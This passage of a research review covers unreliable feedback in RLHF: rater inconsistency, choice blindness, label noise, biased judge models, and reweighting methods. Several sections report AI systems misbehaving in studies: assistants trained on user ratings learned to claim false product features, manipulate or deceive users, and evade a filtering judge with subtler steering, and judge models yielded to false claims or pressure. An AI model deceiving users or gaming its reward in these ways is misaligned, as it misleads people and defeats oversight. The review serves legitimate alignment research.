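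The prompts that made the same request in different words are the most informative. Two of them asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while overriding its safety systems. One rater gave the first version 100 and the second 0. The averages were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted the group's scores too. Another pair asked how to look for weaknesses in an app. For that pair, 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. Hiring more raters would fix individual swings that cancel out, as in the app pair, but not a shift in the average, as in the reactor pair. However, there were only three such pairs, and a single researcher judged the prompts in each to be equivalent.

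To find out why raters contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues read the 44 PRISM cases in which a rater had scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases into four kinds.

| Explanation | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
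| Confusion or inattention | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

The researchers acknowledge that the sorting is a matter of interpretation. An absent opinion and a very unstable one can produce the same scores. All 18 greetings, thank-yous and similar exchanges were placed in the "no real opinion" row, but this is weak support for the scheme because the researchers had used the type of content to help decide the row. They also looked only at contradictions, so the table cannot show how common any of these problems is. Erratic ratings of greetings do a developer little harm. Unstable ratings would matter more for ethics or politics, but only four of the 44 cases involved those subjects.

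### What filtering by consistency changes

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of consistency for the filtering test. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that rater's scores. They counted raters as consistent if their scores varied little within themes.

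The more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13 points higher on average. The researchers drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent raters changed this label for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they count 17 prompts whose label changed when only the consistent half voted, and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. The 18.6% would match the two counts combined (28 prompts) if the set had 150 prompts. In that case, removing only the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of labels.

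Either way, filtering changes what a reward model would learn. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would learn something better. They had no independent standard of how harmful each prompt was. A developer who kept only the consistent raters would get a stricter assistant, and someone who thinks assistants already refuse too much would consider that worse.

The consistency measure also penalises some careful raters. One rater might give 95 to every prompt about self-harm, while another gives 95 to a prompt from someone who wants instructions and 30 to a prompt from someone who wants to avoid the risks. The second rater has drawn a sensible distinction, but the filter is more likely to remove them because their scores vary more. Raters who score most of the harmful prompts near 100 also have little room to vary, which could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

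Asking exactly the same question twice would avoid this problem, but a biased rater can pass that test too. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer. An unbiased rater picks at random and makes the same choice twice half the time. A rater whose preference for length adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing the long answer picks it 88% of the time, and so makes the same choice twice 79% of the time. If half the raters are of each kind, the long answer gets 69% of the votes. If the developer keeps only the raters who repeated their choice on one such pair, the long answer gets 73% of the votes on the next pair, so filtering has increased the bias.

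Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency does not guarantee a valid rating. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would pass every test of consistency, even if the developer meant something else by the word.

Some developers instead drop comparisons on which raters disagree with each other. This can throw away real differences of opinion. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts the causes of such disagreement into ten kinds under four headings: unclear tasks, style, refusals and errors. Only the errors are clearly worth removing. The paper also reports that standard reward models strongly favour one answer even when raters are divided, so a narrow majority can look like a consensus.

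Repeating questions is still a cheap way to catch people who answer at random. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the questions, with at least 15 to 20 repeats for each rater, would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers cannot replace these repeats by screening raters on their background, because age, education, politics and personality barely predicted who answered inconsistently.

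### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when somebody secretly reverses their choice. The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which people chose between two photographs of faces, then explained their choice after the experimenters had secretly swapped in the face they had turned down. They noticed only 13% of the swaps, a failure that psychologists call choice blindness.

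Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's ratings. After about half of the choices, Wu showed participants their chosen answer on a new page and asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, Wu showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

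One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

The experiment's results are consistent with raters having preferences. The participants had chosen before the swap, and Wu did not ask them to choose again. In 35% of the swaps, the reason they gave fitted their original choice, so they remembered something about why they had made it. In another 36%, the reason was too vague to fit either answer. They used details from the answer they had not picked to defend it in only 21% of the swaps.

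Nine participants also noticed the swap but said so only in a questionnaire afterwards. Swaps were hard to spot because the page showed one answer without a label, whereas professional rating tools often keep both answers on the screen.

The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many ratings are wrong, because ordinary rating platforms record the rater's choice without swapping it. Wu's participants agreed with the original raters on only 56% of pairs, not far above chance, which is a better sign that ratings are unreliable. The experiment does show that written reasons are a poor check on ratings, so a developer who asks raters to justify their choices cannot assume that a fluent reason is the real one.

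### How wrong labels weaken a reward model

To measure how much wrong ratings would matter, Wu also swapped the winner and the loser in a random share of Anthropic's 160,800 training comparisons. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data and tested them on comparisons with the original labels.

For the smaller reward model, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at 33%. But accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, fell only slightly. It measures how often the model ranks the preferred answer higher, and for the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels wrong and by 4.5 points with 30% wrong.

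The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. Suppose raters prefer the better of two answers 88% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2 in the scores. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the better answer wins

0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 12% ≈ 65%

of the time, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.63. The better answer is still ahead, so accuracy does not change.

A developer could offset the smaller leads by raising the optimisation strength s, but only roughly, because large leads shrink more than small ones. A lead of 4 falls to 0.81. The reward model then gives similar scores to an answer that is somewhat better and one that is far better.

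Random errors in the labels also made the length bias worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were wrong.

To test whether this would affect an assistant, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on uncorrupted labels then scored the picks. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice, although each model trained on reversed labels gave its own picks higher scores as it chose from more answers. With half the labels reversed, the improvement disappeared, as expected, because the labels then contained no information. The scoring model had learned from ordinary human ratings, so it had whatever biases those raters shared.

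A shared bias mostly reverses labels on close calls rather than at random. For example, a preference for length worth 0.85 can overturn a lead of 0.5 but will rarely overturn a lead of 3. One of Wu's tests came closer to this by reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest leads. This nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest leads left most of it intact. The result suggests that a bias could do more damage than the same number of careless mistakes, although Wu did not test a real bias, such as a preference for length or agreement.

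### Judge models under the same test

Replacing human raters with judge models does not clearly help. Wu asked fifteen language models, all released in 2024 or 2025, to choose between two answers and explain why, then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected this false statement. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

Some of the models that passed seem to have relied on their own written explanation. When Wu had them state only their choice, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. The acceptance rate of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 1.5% to 52%.

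Pressure was much more effective than deception. In another version, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time. Developers can avoid arguing with a judge model themselves, but many of the conversations it assesses include people with firm opinions, who might also influence a model that switches this easily.

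### Confident wording and missed errors

An older study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), found a bias that pushes most raters in the same direction. The researchers asked several AI models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice, and added hidden instructions that made some answers sound authoritative and others unsure. Online raters then marked factual errors, and were told to look things up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves.

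| Tone of the answer | Factual errors according to raters | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

In ordinary answers, raters marked errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. They marked them less than a tenth as often in assertive answers and more than half as often in cautious ones. Raters were most suspicious of the cautious answers, although these had the fewest errors. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers checked only 300 answers, about 60 in each of five styles, and knew what they were testing.

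A separate group of raters scored the answers for overall quality, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Raters may reward confidence, or good answers may tend to sound confident. In an earlier part of the study, a factual error lowered the overall score much less than refusing to answer did. A reward model fitted to such scores would rate a confident guess higher than an admission of ignorance.

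The researchers also found weak evidence that training on human ratings makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were equally good, but the models differed in many other ways.

### Stress as a possible bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could bias many raters at once. Large groups of raters often work for the same contractor on the same schedule, and some read distressing material. The paper proposes that people under this kind of strain come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user.

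They illustrate the effect with made-up numbers. Suppose a fifth of the ratings come from stressed raters, and stress raises the chance that they choose the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, and hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't correct it.

The idea that stress changes how raters compare answers is a hypothesis without data. Most of the evidence that this kind of work is stressful comes from content moderators, who spend their days on violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for drift in raters' choices during a working session or after a run of distressing prompts. Their most direct prediction is that raters come to like validation more as they see more distressing material. Testing this would require work histories that only the companies have.

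### Changing the question

Developers can also try to get better judgements in the first place. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to judge the way a training algorithm assumes they do.

Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid, where each move subtracted points and reaching the destination added many. They could judge a clip by the points the vehicle collected or by how good its decisions were. The two can conflict, because a poor decision can have a good outcome, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. When left to themselves, participants judged more by decisions than by points, although most algorithms assume that people judge by points.

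The researchers first displayed either the points collected or the points lost through bad decisions next to each clip. About 40 people saw each version, and their choices shifted towards the quantity they were shown. This shows that people can be influenced, but a developer could not use this method, because calculating the numbers requires the reward that the ratings are supposed to reveal.

Training people to work out one of the quantities for themselves also changed their choices. Each group had ten people. In a new game, people who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned to judge decisions chose no differently from an untrained group. The researchers suspect this second group was tired, since judging decisions takes more effort, and the group may also have had less room to improve.

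The simplest change was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly but significantly towards counting points, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. Each group had only nine people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. In another version of the game, which involved chance, a question meant to encourage one way of judging produced a significant shift towards a different one.

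A better match with the algorithm usually led to a better learned reward, but the algorithm learned a worse reward from the choices of people trained to count points than from those of untrained people.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to chat assistants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the scoring rules beforehand, and no such rules exist for good advice. The two ways of judging also largely coincide when a rater assesses a single reply, as most raters of chat answers do. Even a rater who follows the intended method perfectly can still believe a false statement.

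### Rating advice after seeing what happened

Raters might catch more false statements if they knew how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop where an assistant helped customers choose between three products. The assistant could see all the features and the customer could not, so a customer who needed an 8K television had to trust what the assistant said about the resolution.

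The researchers trained one version of the assistant on ratings that customers gave as soon as the conversation ended, and the other on ratings that customers gave after finding out whether the product they had bought met their needs. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and supplied the ratings.

With immediate ratings, customers became more satisfied as training went on, while the real value of their purchases fell. The assistant had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With delayed ratings, satisfaction and real value both rose, and the assistant admitted when no product was suitable.

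Two hundred people then used the trained assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The real-value scale gives 1 for the cheapest suitable product, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. Right after the conversation, people could not tell the misleading assistant from the honest one. Hosking and colleagues had found that raters overlooked confident errors in existing answers. In this study, training on immediate ratings also taught an assistant to make such errors.

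Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the assistant's lack of control over the evidence. When customers rate an assistant immediately, it can earn a better rating by raising their hopes. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant said about the product, so the assistant gains nothing from false promises, even if the simulation is imperfect.

The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. On a standard test where lower scores are better, the assistant scored 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on delayed ones. These differences could be due to chance. But the researchers trained the assistant only on shopping, so even a small improvement elsewhere would be encouraging.

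Because a language model supplied the training ratings, the experiment does not show how well the method would work with human raters. Shopping is also an easy case. A list of features shows whether a television is 8K, and few people would dispute that a customer judges it more accurately after unpacking it. For advice about a career or a marriage, the simulation would have to predict what happens over years, and a bad prediction would mislead the rater.

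Knowing the outcome can also create a new bias, as the lottery example suggests. A rater who learns that a reckless investment paid off may reward the advice that led to it. Showing raters several simulated outcomes of the same advice might help, since the investment would lose money in most of the simulations.

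## Trials that give less weight to judgements a model flags as biased

Most existing ratings come from people who never learned how the advice turned out, but a developer may still want to use them. Horter and colleagues try to correct such ratings afterwards by having a judge model decide which choices should count for less. In their main experiment, three out of four votes favoured the biased answer, yet the model trained on those votes chose the unbiased answer about two thirds of the time. But the votes were artificial, and nearly all the useful information came from the judge.

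### From a suspicion to a weight

The judge gives the chosen answer a score D between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the chance that the choice reflects a bias. A formula turns D into a value of β for that one comparison:

β = σ(k(t − D))

The cut-off t is the level of suspicion at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, Horter and colleagues used t = 0.4 and k = 30. With these values, β falls from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5, so it is close to one or zero except near the cut-off.

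The score depends on both the question and the rater's answer. An answer to the Linda problem keeps nearly full weight if it is right and loses most of its weight if it is wrong. Horter and colleagues argue that a sound choice is especially informative on a question that most people get wrong.

They then fit the reward model by making the following quantity, summed over all comparisons, as small as possible:

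−log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

Here β is inside the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model. An alternative is to leave β at 1 and multiply the whole expression by a weight. Both versions give the same ranking of two answers, but with different margins between them.

The last step trains the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that the reward model scores above the group's average.

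### Reversing a three-to-one majority

Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the sound answer. When the two scores are equal, each vote pushes them apart in proportion to its β. The biased answer therefore comes out ahead if

3 × β(biased) > 1 × β(sound)

With three biased votes against one sound vote, the sound answer wins only if each biased vote counts for less than a third as much as the sound one. With five against one, each has to count for less than a fifth as much. If biased votes have a weight of 0.05 and the sound vote 0.95, the three biased votes add up to 0.15, and the sound answer leads by about 2.5 points. If the weights multiplied the whole expression instead, the lead would be about 1.8.

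As in the earlier example about length, using a single β for every vote leaves the majority's choice ahead. The biased answer leads by 1.1 points at β = 1 and by 11 at β = 0.1, because with a smaller β it takes a larger gap to produce the same votes. Random weights do not help either, because on average they are the same for both sides.

The judge's weights, by contrast, can overturn almost any majority. Suppose the judge is nearly undecided and gives the biased answer a D of 0.55 and the sound one 0.45. With Horter and colleagues' settings, a sound vote then counts about 17 times as much as a biased one, so one sound vote would outweigh sixteen biased ones.

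β cannot measure how rational a rater was, although Horter and colleagues describe it that way, because its value depends on which answer the rater chose. The chances of choosing the two answers have to add up to 100%, but if the sound answer is 2 points better and the weights are again 0.95 and 0.05, the formula gives 87% for the sound answer and 47.5% for the biased one. The method is better understood as a weighted vote in which the judge sets the weights.

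### Artificial votes on two sets of questions

The larger experiment used CogBias, a dataset for testing language models introduced in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). It contains 30,000 tests of 30 biases, all involving management decisions. Each test has two versions. In one test of anchoring, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. A manager who ignores that number should give the same answer both times, but nothing in the test shows what share would be wise.

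Horter and colleagues turned each test into a choice between the least biased and most biased options, according to the dataset's own measure, and counted the least biased as correct. They left out stereotyping because they consider it a social bias, so 29 biases remained.

The smaller experiment used BRU, a set of 205 multiple-choice questions from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (2024). The questions have right answers and cover eight reasoning errors, such as the gambler's fallacy.

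In both experiments, the researchers made up the votes instead of collecting them from human raters. Each question normally got three votes for the biased option and one for the correct option. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on these votes and then had it answer new questions by choosing A or B. The judge for CogBias was a version of Mistral-7B that the model's developer had tuned to follow instructions.

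| Biased votes for each sound vote | Correct with β = 1 throughout | Correct with the judge's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When β was fixed at 1 and a quarter of the votes went to the correct option, the model chose that option only 1.8% of the time, because policy training optimises for the higher score rather than matching the vote shares. Other fixed values and random ones did about as badly. None of these could have reversed the majority, so beating them is little evidence of how good the judge's weights are.

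Training with the judge's weights raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 25 percentage points from 42.4%, which was below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The training also rewarded the model for answering in the required format, which may account for part of the gain. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 60.0%. Mistral-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, barely changed, so the training did not noticeably damage its other knowledge.

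The BRU results are weaker. The judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, recognised the more biased answer 98% of the time, but the trained model was correct on only 49.2% of attempts, which is no better than guessing. This may be because it had only about 160 questions to learn from. Training with fixed weights did far worse, at 9–10%. The untrained model scored 8 points lower than the trained one, but with only 21 test questions this difference could be due to chance.

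Horter and colleagues also gave this model 100 anchoring questions from CogBias, and it was correct 44.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. The improvement was statistically significant, but the model still scored below chance.

### How accurate the judge has to be

On CogBias, the judge identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time, but its accuracy varied widely between biases. Compared with a fixed β, its weights improved the trained model by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point on the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. Across all biases, the rank correlation between the judge's accuracy and the improvement was 0.84. The average of 67.6% therefore combines biases the trained model usually avoided with others it almost never avoided.

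A simple calculation suggests why there were so few results in between. Assume that the judge either keeps a vote or removes it, that its mistakes are random, and that the reward model learns one general lesson about each bias. If raters choose the biased answer with probability q, and the judge is right with probability p, then

- sound votes that the judge keeps make up (1 − q)p of all votes
- biased votes that it keeps make up q(1 − p)

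The first number is larger exactly when p > q, that is, when the judge is right more often than the raters are biased. If biased votes outnumber the others three to one, the judge has to be right more than 75% of the time, and at five to one, more than 83%. This fits the data fairly well, since every bias with almost no improvement had a judge accuracy below 80%.

Horter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method works even when the judge is unreliable. They added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. They then divided how strongly the weights favoured the sound vote when the judge was right by how strongly they favoured the biased vote when it was wrong. This ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12, and they count anything above 1 as a benefit. However, they only recalculated the weights and did not train a model with them. By the calculation above,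 a judge that is right 57% of the time could not overturn a three-to-one majority. Training showed almost no benefit for the biases on which the real judge's accuracy was about that low.

They also report that a poor judge did no harm, but with fixed weights the model was already correct only 1.8% of the time, so it had little room to get worse. The untrained model was correct 42.4% of the time on average, so a developer with a poor judge might do better not to train on such votes.

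### What the votes added

The first row of the table shows that the judge can do this without the votes. Each answer to every question has one vote there, so the votes contain no information about which answer is better. The trained model still reached 82.7%, almost exactly the judge's own accuracy. Adding more biased votes made the results worse. Training on the judge's verdicts alone might have worked as well or better, but Horter and colleagues did not test this.

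The researchers also used correct answers to tune the method. For certain biases the judge's scores tended to favour the wrong option, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias, 580 in total, to decide when to reverse them. Twenty examples are enough to detect a judge that is usually wrong, but too few if its accuracy is close to 50%. If a judge is right 55% of the time, 20 examples will wrongly suggest reversing its scores about a quarter of the time. The researchers chose k and t by checking which values worked best on labelled questions.

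A developer with real ratings would have to know which biases to look for and which one might affect each comparison. They would also need the right answers for a sample of the comparisons each bias might affect, so they would still need information from outside the ratings.

Horter and colleagues defend using a language model as the judge by arguing that recognising a bias is easier than avoiding it. Language models are trained on a lot of text about anchoring, so they may detect it in somebody else's answer even if they would make the same mistake themselves. They also cite work in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed the weaker one. Horter and colleagues accept that letting a language model overrule people risks paternalism, but they let it do this only for errors that psychologists have documented for decades.

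These are good reasons to learn from a judge, but they do not explain why a developer would also need the votes. Votes could be useful when the judge can detect one bias but is otherwise poor at assessing the quality of an answer. For example, it might detect that a confident tone had swayed a rater but be unable to tell which of two medical explanations patients would find clearer. These experiments could not test whether votes help in such cases, because in every pair the less biased answer was correct by definition.

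### Detecting a preference for agreement

Neither experiment includes a bias towards answers that agree with the user. The closest biases in CogBias are the bandwagon effect (following what others do), confirmation bias and social desirability bias, and the tests for these are about managers' decisions.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's ratings and reversed some of the labels so that the more sycophantic answer won. In a second version, they reversed labels in favour of the longer answer. They then tried to find the reversed labels using a small set of comparisons they trusted and an influence function, which estimates how a reward model's errors on the trusted set would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. A comparison that would increase those errors is suspicious.

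Given one reversed label and one untouched label, this method ranked the reversed one as more suspicious about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy (chance would be 50%). Sycophancy was harder to detect than length with every method tested, because recognising it requires understanding what the user believes. As judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 15 and 12 percentage points fewer of the sycophantic labels at the same false-alarm rate. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

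A 71% detector is of limited use when biased labels are rare. The researchers had reversed about 625 of the 15,000 labels for sycophancy. Such a detector might flag two thirds of those and a third of the others, which is more than eleven untouched labels for every reversed one. Some of the untouched labels may reflect the raters' own biases, but filtering out every flagged label would still remove many sound judgements.

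The method did better when Min and colleagues looked only at the most suspicious cases in the original ratings, without reversing any labels. They used a trusted set that favoured concise answers to pick the 100 most suspicious comparisons, then asked people to check them. The reviewers thought 47 had the wrong label, 38 had the right one and 15 were ties. In a random sample of 100, they thought 13 had the wrong label. A developer could send the suspicious cases back for a second opinion, since dropping them all would also discard the 38 that the reviewers thought were right.

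Influence functions don't need a judge model, but someone still has to decide which comparisons to trust. About 50 trusted comparisons were enough, provided they resembled the training data. Using a trusted set from a different collection of ratings lowered the figure from 80% or 71% to 62%.

A judge model may also be biased towards agreement. Wu found that many models change their choice when someone insists that the other answer is better. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined judges that follow rubrics (written scoring guides) that a language model had composed to promote values such as courtesy and harmony. When a rubric expressed these values as validating the user or avoiding conflict, training with GRPO could make the assistant more sycophantic. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) reports that judges can also favour an answer because of its position, its length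 or the model family that produced it.

### Weighting by the difficulty of the question

In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024), two years before Horter and colleagues' work, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan proposed adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how reliable a rater is likely to be on a given comparison. Harder questions get a lower β, whichever answer the rater picks. When they tested this where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods.

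Because β does not depend on the choice, the formula still gives probabilities that add up to 100%, but it cannot reverse a majority on any single question. It works by changing which questions the reward model learns most from. If raters check facts on easy questions but judge by length when a question is too hard, extra weight on the easy ones trains the reward model to favour accurate answers. It may then do the same on the hard ones.

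Horter and colleagues compared the two approaches on BRU. When only the question affected the weight, the trained model was correct 9.4% of the time, no better than with a fixed β. When only the chosen answer affected it, the model was correct 54.6% of the time, and when both did, 50.2%. But difficulty weighting had little chance of doing well in this test, because the artificial votes favoured the biased answer by three to one on every question, so there were no easy questions on which the votes were mostly sound. Real raters probably do better on some questions than on others, which is the situation Singhal and colleagues had in mind.

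Laidlaw later worked on a different response to unreliable feedback. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated poor supervision, partly by having small language models supply the example answers and the comparisons between answers. They found that repeatedly improving the examples a model learns to imitate was more useful than training it on preferences.

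In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues object that DPO treats comparisons that divide raters the same as unanimous ones, and propose using reliability to guide training. This could limit the damage from careless votes and unclear questions, but like other methods based on disagreement, it would miss a bias that raters share.

### Filtering feedback from users

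Developers can also use a judge to filter reactions from an assistant's own users, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Training on the simulated users' reactions taught a small assistant to manipulate or deceive those who rewarded it for doing so. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which it considered the assistant's behaviour harmful.

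Filtering reduced the harmful behaviour in some settings and backfired in others. In one case, the assistant stopped telling an outright lie but learned to steer users in a subtler way that the judge was more likely to miss. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, including one that used the flagged conversations as examples of what to avoid, and none was clearly best.

In other settings, the judge filtered the training data throughout, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge let through. The judge could recognise this behaviour as harmful in the final assistant.

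This problem did not arise with Horter and colleagues' method, because their judge assessed a fixed set of choices once and the trained model could only answer A or B. An assistant that writes its own replies and trains on new reactions in every round has many more chances to find something that users like and the judge misses.

Developers who train on real users' reactions have also limited how much those reactions count overall. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), an assistant trained to attract "love" reactions began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", which had often drawn that reaction before. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% with heavy weight on the reactions, and to 2.0% with moderate weight. Only the version trained with heavy weight repeated the word over and over.

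*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar problem with Meta's social chatbots. A reward model trained on user conversations scored one new version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but a measure of users' depth of engagement with it fell by 2.9%. The developers now aim for about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a sign that they have optimised the chatbot too much for the reward model's scores.

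## Trials that estimate raters' shared and individual biases

A developer can estimate the size of raters' biases from the pattern of their votes, instead of having a judge model decide which individual votes look biased. Ferrara and colleagues' Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) estimates θ, how much each rater likes a declared attribute such as length, while training the policy. In trials, BA-DPO removed most of a bias that the researchers had planted and about half of the extra length caused by training on real raters' votes.

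### How a bias term changes what a vote teaches

In ordinary DPO, each vote pushes the policy towards the chosen answer with weight σ(−u), where u is the lead that the policy already gives that answer, so votes that the policy already predicts change it little. BA-DPO changes the weight to σ(−u − b), where b is θ if only the chosen answer has the attribute, −θ if only the rejected answer has it, and zero if both or neither have it.

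Suppose a policy is indifferent between a long and a short answer (u = 0), and a rater's θ for length is 1. If the rater picks the long answer, the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27, because the bias already explains part of the vote. If the rater picks the short answer despite the bias, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

When the two answers are equally good, this rater picks the long one 73% of the time. Votes for the long answer have a weight of 0.27 and votes for the short one have a weight of 0.73, so the pushes towards and away from length are both 0.73 × 0.27, and the policy doesn't change. Under DPO both votes have a weight of 0.50, so the policy drifts towards long answers.

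Unlike Horter and colleagues' method, BA-DPO derives its weights from a consistent model of the votes and needs no judge. It raises θ when raters choose responses with the attribute more often than expected from the current scores and biases, and lowers θ when they choose them less often.

### Differences between raters are fixed, but the shared level is not

Suppose two raters compare answers that are identical except for the attribute. Rater A picks the answer with the attribute 82% of the time (log-odds of 1.5), and rater B picks it 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5). At least two explanations fit these rates.

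| Explanation | Real value of the attribute | A's bias | B's bias | A's log-odds | B's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute is worthless | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The attribute is worth 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In the second explanation, the attribute does improve an answer, but A overrates it and B underrates it. Other pairs of answers do not show which explanation is right. If one answer is also better by 0.7 in content, both explanations add the same 0.7. If both answers have the attribute, its value cancels out. A developer can add any amount to the attribute's value and subtract it from every rater's bias without changing any predicted vote.

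The difference between A and B, however, is 1 in both rows. Raters who judge the same pair face the same difference in scores, so any difference in their log-odds must equal the difference in their biases. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this determines the differences between all raters' biases if shared pairs link the whole pool, with A sharing a pair with B, B sharing one with C, and so on. Only pairs in which exactly one answer has the attribute count as links. If the pool splits into two groups that share no such pair, each group has its own unknown level of bias.

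So one number remains undetermined, namely how much of the raters' shared preference counts as bias rather than quality. It has a large effect on the assistant, because counting an extra amount c as quality multiplies the policy's odds of using the attribute by e^(s·c) in the ideal solution. Ferrara and colleagues describe two ways to choose the number, which they call anchors. One keeps the reference policy's rate, so that the whole shared preference counts as bias. The other sets a target, for example that half of all signatures should be women's names. They call the choice normative, and the developer has to make it.

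BA-DPO uses the reference policy's rate by default, but its loss function doesn't enforce this. The policy starts at the reference and all bias estimates start at zero, and training could change either one to fit the votes. The bias estimates change first because the researchers gave them a much higher learning rate. When they made the policy learn four times as fast in one check on a small model, the share of the bias removed fell from 93% to 72% for one attribute and from 84% to 55% for another, although the estimated biases hardly changed. How much bias the method removes therefore depends partly on training settings.

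### A planted bias towards names

Ferrara and colleagues planted biases in their data so that they would know how much there was to remove. They took about 7,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and added signatures to most of them. The first names in the signatures came from published studies of discrimination and signalled both a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters, each with their own planted biases, then cast four votes on each pair in total. On average, the raters favoured women's names and names associated with Black Americans by about one point in log-odds. The reference policy used each kind of name about equally often.

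| | Women's names, small model | Women's names, larger model | Black-associated names, small model | Black-associated names, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 47% | 52% | 52% |
| After DPO | 96% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
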